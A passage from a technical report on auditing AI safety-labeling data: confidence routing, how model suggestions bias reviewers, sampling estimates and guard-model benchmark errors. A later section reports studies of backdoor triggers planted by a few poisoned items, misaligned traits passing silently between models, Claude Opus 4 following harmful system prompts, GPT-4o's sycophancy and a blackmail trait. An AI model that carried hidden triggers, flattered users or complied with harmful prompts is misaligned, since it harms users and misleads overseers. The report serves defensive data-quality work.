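None of the routers tested by Shi and colleagues came close to 78%. The routers used several measures of confidence, including the model's own estimate and agreement among five answers. Some rules chose whichever source was more confident, and others sent a question to people when the model's confidence fell below a cutoff. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and answer sources, the routers averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. The best rule for each combination was chosen by its test score, which should have inflated the routers' results. With all the test questions pooled, the best router for Sonnet and unassisted people gained about one point over Sonnet alone.

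The confidence measures weren't good enough at identifying errors. Sonnet stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Confidence also doesn't measure whether a person would do better. On culture questions where Sonnet's five answers were split, people were right in 33 of their disagreements with Sonnet, and Sonnet was right in 17. On reasoning puzzles, Sonnet was right in 17 and people were right in 11, probably because the puzzles that were hard for Sonnet were often hard for people too.

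Some rules sent few or no questions to people. With Gemini as the model, one cutoff sent people only 54 of 3,163 questions and recovered 15 of the 418 answers that people could have corrected. Another rule always chose Gemini. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 questions that people got right. A router based on agreement kept all 39 wrong answers.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) reports better results with a similar rule. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini was accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search tool was right on 87.7%, and the majority of several human raters was right on 80.6%. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times per sentence and sent people the 280 sentences on which at most 62% of the valid runs agreed. On those, people were right 71.3% of the time and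 the fact-checker 60.5%. Using the human answers for them corrected a net 30 sentences and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Several differences may explain the better result. The fact-checker's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and people did clearly better than it on sentences where its confidence was low. People could also search the web for evidence, while for many of the questions about deception or preferences, there was nothing to look up. The results from Shi and colleagues fit this explanation, since their best router raised accuracy from 81.2% for Sonnet alone to 86.2% on a set of factual questions that required searching.

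How the researchers chose their cutoffs may also explain part of the difference. Shi and colleagues set theirs using separate training questions pooled from several datasets. Jain and colleagues chose 62% because it gave one of the best results on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain on new sentences would probably be smaller.

Safety labeling can resemble either task. A reviewer can look up whether a chemical is a controlled precursor, but has to judge whether a user who asks about it seems to mean harm. Routing by confidence is more likely to help with questions the reviewer can look up.

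### How suggestions change people's answers

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of model assistance for reviewers. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, with a short reason for each, and didn't show its confidence. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it had high confidence in.

| | No assistance | Suggested answers | Divided questions |
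|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Showing people the model's suggested answers barely changed overall accuracy, but people did better on the questions the model got right and much worse on the ones it got wrong, where their help was most valuable. The share of questions on which a person could correct the model fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%, so even a perfect router would have reached only about 72% accuracy.

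The suggestions often included the right answer, but this didn't help reviewers much. In the deception dataset, when Sonnet's top choice was wrong and another suggestion was right, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time. They didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so its reasons for the wrong answer were probably more persuasive.

These comparisons are observational. The researchers ran the three conditions as separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so differences between the groups could explain some of the drop. The two kinds of assistance also used different models, so the results can't show which kind is better.

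Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found a similar effect in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. In the main part, annotators labeled 200 quotes from conversations about COVID-19 in New York, using 20 labels such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labeled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, the human labels included 40% of those GPT-4 had chosen. When annotators saw GPT-4's labels first, this rose to 81–87%. Telling them the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

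The suggestions also made the labels look more reliable. Full agreement among the five annotators on GPT-4's labels rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted those labels in advance, and annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident. But a shared suggestion can produce agreement even if it is wrong. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.79 against the labels people chose after seeing its suggestions and 0.47 against the unassisted labels.

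The experiment had no independent correct labels, so GPT-4 may have improved some answers. Its influence could still change a study's conclusions. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest reason for getting vaccinated in the unassisted labels, with four quotes, but annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions gave that label to 19 quotes.

Suggestions didn't save time either. Annotators averaged 54 seconds per quote without them and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, although the longer times include answering an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful.

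### Evidence without a verdict

Some kinds of help avoid this problem. For sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence, Jain and colleagues showed separate groups of raters different parts of its output. One group saw only search results and selected quotations from web pages. Others also saw the fact-checker's reasoning, its verdict or its confidence.

Raters who saw only search results and quotations averaged 73.3% accuracy, compared with 67.3% for unassisted raters, and were the only group to do significantly better. Where the fact-checker was right, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the reasoning and the verdict helped more when the fact-checker was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

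In a follow-up with more raters per sentence, most of the people who saw the evidence answered correctly on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences. Using their majority answers brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing to unassisted people. Some of these raters had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

Raters improved with practice. In a later round, unassisted raters averaged 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first. By then, the evidence no longer helped on the low-confidence sentences, and showing raters the full output with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. A team should therefore retest any assistance as its reviewers gain experience.

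### Setting up the review

The safest default is for reviewers to label each item before they see the model's answer. They would read the prompt and the policy, then record a label and the policy clause that supports it. They move on if their label matches the model's. Otherwise, the interface can show the model's reason, and the reviewer can keep or change the label. The team should save both the original and final labels to measure how often reviewers correct a mistake after seeing the model's reason, and how often they introduce one.

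Shi and colleagues and Jain and colleagues both cite earlier research suggesting that people rely less on bad advice if they commit to an answer first, though neither group tested this procedure. The procedure also adds little work, since most items will need only one decision.

Before reviewers choose a label, the team can still show them evidence. For a safety prompt, this might be a translation, the definition of a technical term, the rest of the conversation, or similar cases the team has already decided. The evidence should include reasons to permit the prompt as well as reasons to block it. Showing a reviewer only the clause on vehicle theft next to a question about a locked car would suggest an answer almost as strongly as showing a verdict.

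The review queue should include some items that the models labeled with high confidence. With 6,000 reviews, a team might use 4,500 on the highest-priority items and draw the other 1,500 at random from the confident ones. In the million-prompt example, those 1,500 would include about 45 locked-car questions. If half of the 1,500 came from flagged prompts, they would include about 390. Reviewers shouldn't know why an item is in the queue, because they might look harder for mistakes in items they know a model labeled with low confidence.

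The 1,500 is only a starting guess. If reviewers correct more high-impact errors per hour on confident items than on uncertain ones, the team should shift more of its time to the confident items. This search for errors doesn't replace the audit.

A small pilot can show whether routing is worthwhile. Reviewers could label 300 items without assistance, and experts who haven't seen the reviewers' or the model's answers could then decide the correct labels. The team can use the correct labels to fill in a table of opportunity and risk for each major category. If reviewers make serious mistakes more often than the model does on, say, chemistry questions, those questions should go to a chemist or stay with the model.

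When comparing kinds of assistance, the team should use the same number of reviewers per item. At one point, Shi and colleagues had about seven unassisted answers per question on one dataset and about three assisted ones. The unassisted group looked better because more people had voted, so the researchers had to remove the extra answers to make the comparison fair.

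## Auditing the labels, the assembled dataset and the trained model

Teams fill review queues with the labels that seem most likely to be wrong, so the error rate in a queue doesn't show how common errors are in the whole dataset. Suppose reviewers check the 6,000 most suspicious prompts in the million-prompt example and find that 1,800 of the labels, or 30%, are wrong. In the version without the policy gap, 11,800 labels are wrong overall, or 1.2%. From the review alone, the team would know only that the dataset had at least 1,800 errors, and couldn't tell whether the other 994,000 labels contained 10,000 more or none.

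To estimate the total number of errors, the team has to draw items at random and record each item's chance of selection. Suspicious items can still have a higher chance. For example, the team could review 1 in 10 of the 40,000 most suspicious prompts and 1 in 480 of the other 960,000, for a total of 6,000 reviews. Each error found in the first group then counts as 10 errors in the estimate, and each error found in the second counts as 480. This method fails if some items can't be selected, as when a queue skips every prompt on which the models agree.

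### When an audit finds no errors

A clean audit still leaves room for errors. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n random items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the statistical rule of three, a team that finds no errors in 300 random items can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

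A 1% bound is a weak guarantee for rare harms. In the example, the labeler left 972,200 prompts unflagged, and 2,000 of these (0.2%) are misses. A random sample of 300 unflagged prompts would have a 54% chance of containing no misses. The 1% bound would allow 9,700 misses, in which case the labeler would have caught only 65% of the harmful prompts.

### Estimating how many harmful prompts the labeler missed

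A random sample of 3,000 unflagged prompts should contain about six harmful ones that the labeler missed, and reviewing it would take 50 hours at a minute per prompt. If reviewers find exactly six, the 95% interval for total misses in the collection runs from roughly 700 to 4,200. The labeler caught 18,000 harmful prompts, so the corresponding interval for its recall runs from 81% (18,000 ÷ 22,200) to 96% (18,000 ÷ 18,700).

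The team also has to estimate how many of the flagged prompts are harmful (18,000 here). If reviewers check a random 500 of the 27,800 flagged prompts, they will find that about 65% are harmful, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Sampling the flagged and unflagged prompts separately is a form of stratified sampling. A single random sample of 3,500 from the whole collection would include only about 97 flagged prompts, and the margin of error would be about 10 points.

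The team can also divide the unflagged prompts by risk. Suppose a second model picks out the most suspicious 5% of them, and this group contains 1,400 of the 2,000 misses. The table compares ways to allocate 3,000 reviews. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimated number of misses and the true number.

| Division of the reviews | Misses found, on average | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|
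| Random, ignoring the groups | 6 | 800 |
| 1,500 in each group | 44 | 640 |
| 770 suspicious, 2,230 others | 24 | 580 |
| All 3,000 suspicious | 86 | No estimate for the others |

The division in the third row gives the most precise estimate of the overall miss rate. Each group gets reviews in proportion to its size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's miss rate. This division finds about half as many misses as an even split but spends more review time on the large group, where most of the uncertainty is. It suits a team that wants to know its miss rate, while the last row is better for correcting labels.

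### Correcting for the auditors' own mistakes

These calculations assume that the reviewers are always right. If a reviewer wrongly marks 1% of harmless prompts as harmful, a review of 3,000 unflagged prompts will produce about 30 false discoveries along with the six real misses. The team would then estimate 11,700 misses instead of 2,000, and a recall of 61% instead of 90%. A second person can recheck the 36 prompts in about half an hour, which makes this one of the quickest improvements to an audit. The second person should also check some prompts the first one marked harmless, since reviewers overlook harm too.

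If a team knows how often a labeler errs, it can correct a measured rate directly. The method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, uses the labeler's sensitivity, another word for recall, and its specificity, the share of harmless items it correctly leaves unflagged. A labeler's flags include correct ones and false alarms:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

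Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The labeler in the example flags 2.78% of prompts, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. The corrected rate is 0.0178 ÷ 0.89, or 2%, which matches the true rate. But the team has to estimate the specificity, and when harm is rare, small errors in that estimate can change the corrected rate a lot. If the labeler wrongly flags 5 of 500 harmless test prompts, its true false positive rate could be from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Across that range, the corrected number of harmful prompts would fall from about 27,000 to 5,000.

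*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for rates measured by a model and proposes how to allocate the human labels used to estimate the two error rates. The allocation matters because, at a true rate of 2%, an error in the specificity shifts the corrected rate 49 times as much as an equal error in the sensitivity. For this labeler, the best mix is about 16 harmless prompts for every harmful one.

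*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to peer reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 judged whether two items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used those rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, assuming the error rates were the same throughout. To calculate the margin of error, they resampled whole papers instead of single pairs, because pairs from one paper aren't independent. A safety team has the same problem if its dataset contains many translations or paraphrases of one prompt, and it should sample families of related prompts.

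Assuming constant error rates is risky when a team compares groups. Suppose 2% of both English and Hindi prompts are harmful, but the labeler wrongly flags 1% of harmless English prompts and 2% of harmless Hindi ones. If the team used the English error rates to correct the Hindi results, it would estimate that 3.1% of Hindi prompts are harmful.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this problem in comparisons of two models. The denominator of the correction, called J, is 1 for a perfect labeler and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless items equally often. The variance of the corrected rate grows as 1 ÷ J², so halving J quadruples it. In a test on biology questions, one judge's J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. When Fiedler used the same error rates for both models in this test, a correction confidently favored the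 worse model. A team should therefore measure the labeler's errors separately for each model or language before comparing them.

### Combining model labels with human labels

An audit sample can also improve the model's estimate without any calculation of sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe the method, which survey statisticians know in this simple case as the difference estimator. Count each harmful label as 1 and each harmless label as 0. Over the whole dataset,

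mean human label = mean model label + mean of (human label − model label)

The team already has every model label, so it knows the first term on the right. It can estimate the second from a random audit sample. With N model-labeled items and n audited ones,

estimate = mean model label on N items + mean of (human − model) on n items

If the audited items are separate from the N items, the two terms are independent and their variances add:

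variance = variance of model labels ÷ N + variance of (human − model) ÷ n

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. N is usually so large that the first term hardly matters.

Suppose the team audits a random 3,000 of the million prompts. The sample should contain about 6 misses, which count as +1 each, and 29 false flags, which count as −1 each. All the other differences are 0. Adding the average difference, about −0.78%, to the model's rate of 2.78% gives an estimate of 2%.

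The human labels alone have a variance of 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0196. The differences have a variance of 0.0020 + 0.0098 − 0.0078², or 0.0117, so they give a more precise estimate from the same 3,000 reviews. As a rough rule, the model labels help only if there are fewer wrong labels than harmful items. With the policy gap, about 4% of the labels would be wrong and 2% of the prompts harmful, so the combined estimate would be noisier than one from the human labels alone.

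*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting how much weight the model gets:

estimate = mean human label on the sample + λ × (mean model label on all items − mean model label on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. With yes-or-no labels and a large N, the best λ is the harmful share of flagged items minus the harmful share of unflagged ones, which is 0.65 − 0.002 in the example. The table gives the expected results from 3,000 random human labels, assuming the reviewers are right.

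| Method | 95% interval for harmful prompts | Human labels needed for the same precision without a model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human labels alone | 15,000–25,000 | 3,000 |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 15,700–24,300 | 4,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 16,100–23,900 | 5,000 |
| The same with the best λ | 16,700–23,300 | 7,000 |

The order of the last three rows holds beyond this example. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan and Gladen's correction. It also proves that for yes-or-no labels, the version with the best λ is as precise as any estimate of this kind can be.

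### How many human reviews a team needs

A team usually has to set its review budget before it has any results. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for this. It starts with n₀, the number of reviews the team would need if it had no model. R² is the squared correlation between the human and model ratings, and N is the number of items the model rates. Rearranged, the formula is

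human reviews = N(1 − R²) ÷ (N ÷ n₀ − R²)

If n₀ is 200 and R² is 0.7, having a model rate 2,000 items reduces the number of human reviews needed to 65. Rating more items helps less and less, because the number of reviews can't fall below n₀(1 − R²), which is 60 here. If R² were 0.1, that limit would be 180.

R² can be low even when a labeler seems excellent. In the million-prompt example, the labeler is right on 98.8% of prompts, but R² is only 0.57 because most of the agreement is on harmless prompts. The labeler therefore saves at most 57% of the reviews.

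Kim also calculated how many fewer reviews a team needs if it reviews more items where the model is less reliable. In one design, the model rates two groups of 500 items, with an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The best division is 33 reviews in the first group and 61 in the second, for a total of 94, while reviewing the same share of each group would take about 101. The largest reduction in Kim's comparison was 12.9%, when R² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, the reduction was just over 2%, which may not justify a more complicated design.

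These results come from formulas, and Kim didn't test them in a real review project. The formula needs an R² from a pilot, and if the pilot overestimates it, the team will plan too few reviews. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value. The formula also assumes that human ratings are correct and that each item has one rater, so a team whose reviewers often disagree would need more reviews.

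### Accepting or rejecting whole slices

Many datasets come from several sources and generators, and an overall error rate can hide a bad source or generator. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which built a dataset to train models that check mathematical proofs, divided the data into slices and audited each one separately. A slice was a combination of a problem source, a prompting method and a generating model. One, for example, had proofs of Putnam Competition problems that GPT-5-mini had rephrased.

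Three models judged each proof, one of them three times, and the researchers kept it only if all five judgments agreed. For each slice, they then:

1. generated proofs for 5% of the source problems
2. had people check samples of these in three rounds, reaching about 0.5%, 1% and 2.5% of the slice
3. required the people to agree with the models on 75% of proofs in the first round, 80% in the second and 90% in the third
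4. discarded the whole slice if it failed any round, and otherwise generated the rest and kept the models' unanimous labels

They audited 30 slices and accepted 18, in which people and models agreed on an average of 94.3% of proofs. The audit took under 100 human hours. Checking all roughly 20,000 training examples by hand would have taken at least 1,200 hours, according to an estimate based on another set of 864 proofs.

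Rejecting bad slices early also avoided generating them in full. But each decision used few proofs. The researchers set a minimum of 30 per slice, yet their published table lists five accepted slices with only 22 to 27. The agreement rates use even fewer, between 15 and 28 per accepted slice, apparently because they exclude proofs on which the models disagreed. With 23 proofs and a 90% cutoff, a slice with a true agreement rate of 85% would pass the final round about 31% of the time. The 94.3% average is probably also a little too high, because the researchers calculated it from the same checks they used to choose the slices.

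A slice can also pass while one of its labels is unreliable. For GPT-5-mini's rephrased olympiad proofs, people confirmed all 21 of the models' "correct" labels that they checked but rejected the only "incorrect" one. Agreement was 95%, so the slice passed. It contributed 75 proofs labeled "incorrect" to the training data, even though the only such label that people had checked was wrong.

The same could easily happen in a safety dataset. If 95% of a slice is harmless, an audit of 30 items would include one or two harmful ones. A team that copies this method should set a minimum for each label, such as 30 items labeled harmful and 30 labeled harmless. It could define slices by source, generating model, language and policy category, though auditing hundreds of slices would take far more than 100 hours.

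### Rare planted examples

A dataset can pass all these audits and still train a model badly, partly because an attacker may need only a few examples to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears when the input contains a certain trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean data. If a million-item dataset contained 250 poisoned items, a random audit of 3,000 would have a 47% chance of including none. A 95% chance of including at least one would take about 12,000 items, or 200 hours, and the reviewer would still have to recognize it as poisoned.

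Testing a suspicious source by itself may not work either. Clarke and colleagues instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

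Their explanation is that the name and the number task always appear together in the poisoned data, so nothing in that data links German to the name in particular. The clean lists have the same task without the name or the German influence, so only the name predicts which lists have that influence. Removing the names from the data eliminated the effect.

The researchers found a weaker version of this effect with a harmful trait. They trained a model on examples of cheating at a task, each with a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation) that asked for cheating. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When clean examples made up most of the data, the rate rose to 15.7%. Testing a model trained only on the cheating examples would therefore have underestimated the danger.

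Most of these experiments used two small language models and data the researchers designed for the purpose, so they don't show how often this happens by accident. They do suggest that a team could, with little effort, search for names, tags or templates that appear in only one source and remove or standardize them before mixing the sources. Clarke and colleagues propose this precaution but haven't tested it.

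### Traits that pass through harmless text

The number lists are an example of subliminal learning, first reported in 2025, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. In the original experiment, as summarized in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a "teacher" model told to love owls wrote number sequences, and a "student" model trained on them chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned behavior also passed from teacher to student this way.

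Gisler and colleagues had a teacher model paraphrase 1,000 ordinary sentences unrelated to animals. Another model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the teacher's favorite animal. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a teacher with no favorite animal. When the sentences criticized dolphins, the difference was still 18.1 points. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

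A reviewer who read those paraphrases would have no reason to reject them. A model auditor did no better in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), which trained student models on records of another agent's actions. The auditor recognized all five destructive examples in a test of its ability, but then found only one of 1,200 records to remove. The unsafe behavior transferred at an average rate of 35.5% before this filtering and 41.8% after it. Results varied so much between training runs that the increase is probably noise, but there was no sign that filtering reduced the transfer.

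*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, called a steering vector. This shift slightly changes everything the teacher writes, including numbers. A student trained to reproduce the numbers learns a similar shift, which also affects its answers about animals. When the researchers removed the shift while the teacher wrote, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. The explanation also fits the finding that transfer works best when teacher and student start as the same model, because different models represent the same concept in different directions.

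Other results suggest that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of all the model's existing ones. The effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA sizes and vanished when they trained the full model. It also depended on context. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt from its training and in 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Clarke and colleagues observed the effect when training all of a model's weights, but in most of those runs it disappeared as training continued.

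A model may acquire a trait even without a teacher model. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026), a preliminary note, describes training models on lists of random numbers while excluding selected numbers from the training signal. The choice of excluded numbers changed which animal a model named as its favorite, but the same choice didn't work equally well on different models.

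Most of this evidence concerns small models and animal preferences, and none of these experiments trained a safety classifier. A classifier that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" has fewer ways to express an inherited trait than an assistant does. Still, a team can reduce the risk with little effort by recording which model wrote each item, testing that model for unwanted behavior, and using a generator from a different family than the model it is training. Spending more hours reading the text would probably not help.

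### Datasets that never reach the model

An audit of the examples in a dataset can't find a problem with data that was left out. In 2025, Anthropic found that versions of Claude Opus 4 would often follow a system prompt that requested harmful behavior. For example, when given the role of a shopping assistant for the dark web, the model would try to buy fentanyl and stolen identity information. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes Anthropic's explanation, from its report on the model, that it had "mistakenly omitted the only finetuning dataset that included harmful system prompts". According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic said that restoring the dataset largely solved the problem.

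Every label in the data that reached the model could have been correct. Anthropic discovered the omission by testing the model's behavior and investigating the result. A script could catch this kind of mistake earlier by comparing the datasets a team meant to use, and the number of items in each, with those the training run loaded. It can also report the share of each language and label, which would reveal the kind of drift that HaloGuard's developers had to correct.

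A file can also load correctly and have little effect, for example when a later dataset outweighs it. So each safety dataset should have a matching test of the trained model. A team could write 300 harmful system prompts that don't appear in the training data and count how often the model complies. If it never does, the rule of three puts the compliance rate for prompts of that kind below about 1%. Someone has to write good test prompts, but the team can reuse them for every new version.

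### When the metrics look good

The team also needs a way to act on problems it has no test for. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It wrote in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that its automated evaluations had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it gave the positive results more weight than the testers' concerns.

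The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thought this had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. A label audit probably wouldn't have helped, because a thumbs-up can accurately record what a user liked. The testers had only an impression, but a team can test one fairly quickly. It could write 100 prompts in which a user proposes a bad idea, collect answers from the old and new models, and have people mark the flattering ones without knowing which model wrote them. If the old model flatters the user in 20 answers and the new one in 45, the team has evidence to weigh against the other metrics.

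Removing training examples that visibly display a bad trait may not remove the trait from the trained model. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) studied three traits that a version of Gemini had acquired from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns from example answers. The traits were negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Filtering out the examples that displayed the trait often worked "surprisingly poorly". A team that filters its data this way should therefore retrain the model and measure the trait, because the number of examples removed is a poor indicator of whether the trait is gone.

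## Finding and correcting errors in safety test sets

A team measures a trained model by comparing its answers with the labels in a test set, and some of those labels are wrong too. Correctly labeled examples of the same kind can outweigh a few wrong labels in training data, but every wrong label in a test set makes a right answer count as a failure or a wrong answer count as a success.

Suppose a test set of 1,000 prompts includes 50 locked-car questions that someone wrongly labeled harmful. Classifier A permits all 50 and makes 40 mistakes on other prompts. Classifier B flags all 50 and makes 20 mistakes on other prompts.

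| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real errors | 40 | 70 |
| Errors according to the test | 90 | 20 |

The team would release B, the worse classifier, and the test would count 50 of its 70 errors as correct. The wrong labels could also affect later training. If the team kept working on A and generated new training examples from its 90 apparent failures, 50 of those would be questions that A had answered correctly, and the examples based on those 50 would teach A to flag them.

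Random errors rarely reverse a comparison like the one in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for models that read images. The paper notes that random label swaps could only shrink the effect it measured, but errors that depend on the model's score could enlarge it.

How much label errors matter also depends on how close the models' scores are. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of the labels are wrong in the development set of BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. That is so many that the ranking can't reliably separate the top system from the next 20. *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, corrected the errors it had found in an automatic judge's verdicts on five models, and no model moved more than one place in the ranking.

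### HaloGuard's corrected score

The developers of HaloGuard, the open guard model trained on paired prompts, suspected that many of its apparent failures were errors in the public benchmarks. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that they checked 1,420 failures from two rounds of English tests against their own constitution. They judged 731 (51.5%) to be benchmark mislabels, 648 to be model errors, and 41 to be ambiguous.

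Almost all the mislabels were safe items labeled unsafe. The developers blamed the benchmark for 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the false flags. These figures imply that they reviewed about 930 misses and 490 false flags. After they corrected the mislabels, the smaller model's false negative rate fell from 0.095 to 0.031, and its F1 score rose from 0.909 to 0.953.

Many of these corrections seem reasonable. The benchmark had labeled "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination" as harmful, and few policies would block either. A Spanish request about how to "stalk" someone's Facebook photos is a less clear case. The developers marked it safe because looking at public photos is legal, but a stricter policy on harassment might prohibit it.

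The Facebook example shows a problem with using the constitution as the standard. HaloGuard learned from data generated from that constitution, so its answers will tend to follow the constitution when a benchmark conflicts with it. Some of the 731 "mislabels" may be correct labels under a different policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* doesn't identify the reviewers. They probably knew which answer the model had given, because they had to decide whether the model or the benchmark was wrong.

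A more serious problem is that the developers reviewed only the prompts on which HaloGuard and the benchmark disagreed. If both wrongly called a prompt harmless, it still counted as a success. A hypothetical benchmark with 1,000 prompts labeled harmful and 1,000 labeled harmless shows how much this could matter. At its original error rates, the smaller model would miss 95 of the prompts labeled harmful and flag 43 of those labeled harmless.

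| Step | Misses | Harmful prompts | False negative rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original labels | 95 | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| Reviewers decide that 66 of the misses are harmless | 29 | 934 | 3.1% |
| 3% of the 957 prompts that both called harmless are really harmful | 58 | 963 | 6.0% |

The 3% in the last row is invented, but it would double the corrected rate. The model and the benchmark would also both label 905 prompts harmful. If 5% of those were really harmless, false flags would rise from 43 to 88. The developers found that the benchmark often labels harmless prompts as harmful, so HaloGuard has probably made the same mistake on at least some of the 905.

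The true score could be higher or lower than the corrected one, because the developers reviewed only failures, and reviewing the successes could only lower the score. They call their corrected figures a "conservative lower bound" on performance because they left ambiguous cases as failures and, in one round, had reviewed only 74% of the misses and 63% of the false flags, so reviewing the remaining failures could only improve the score.

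Some of the published numbers are also hard to reconcile. If 77% of the reviewed misses were mislabels and the review covered 74% of all misses, the false negative rate should have fallen to about 4.3%, but the reported rate is 3.1%. Perhaps the mislabels were spread unevenly across the rounds or benchmarks. The larger model's uncorrected false negative rate is 9.6% in one table and 7.7% in another.

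The corrected F1 score can't be compared with other guard models' scores either, since the developers corrected only their own models' results. Rescoring the other models with the corrected labels wouldn't make the comparison fair, because the developers corrected labels only on prompts where HaloGuard had been marked wrong.

### Relabeling difficult prompts

One of HaloGuard's benchmarks is the test portion of WildGuardMix, whose training labels are mostly machine-made. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel some of the English training prompts, mainly to collect descriptions of what each user wanted. The new labels can also be used to check the original ones.

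Three small classifiers, trained on a tenth of the data, estimated the probability that each prompt in the rest was harmful. Six university students with some training in language processing then labeled the prompts whose average estimate was between 0.35 and 0.65, without seeing the original labels. After prompts that were nonsensical or too unclear to label were removed, 1,275 remained.

The students' labels matched the original ones 72.5% of the time. They changed 15.2% of the prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Adversarial prompts, which disguise what the user wants, were the hardest. The students changed 18.7% of them from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the other prompts.

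These rates don't apply to the whole dataset, because the researchers chose difficult prompts. The students also often disagreed with each other. On the 225 prompts that more than one student labeled, kappa was 0.55. If they used the two labels about equally often, two students disagreed on about 22% of these prompts, not much less than the 27.5% on which students disagreed with the original dataset's labels.

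Some evidence suggests that the new labels were better. Ferrao and colleagues trained the same model on the same prompts with each set of labels, and the new labels raised the average F1 score on other tests from 0.800 to 0.811. This small gain is stronger evidence about the labels as a group than about the label on any single disputed prompt.

HaloGuard's review found almost no harmful prompts that a benchmark had labeled safe, while the students found many. The two reviews used different prompts and policies. But HaloGuard's developers reviewed only their model's failures, so they could have found such an error only if the model had flagged the prompt. A review of failures will miss any disguised harmful request that both the benchmark and the model label safe.

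The students' sample has a similar gap. The classifiers that selected it were trained on the original labels, so any type of prompt that those labels consistently got wrong would probably have fallen outside the 0.35 to 0.65 range.

### Labels finalized after seeing the models' answers

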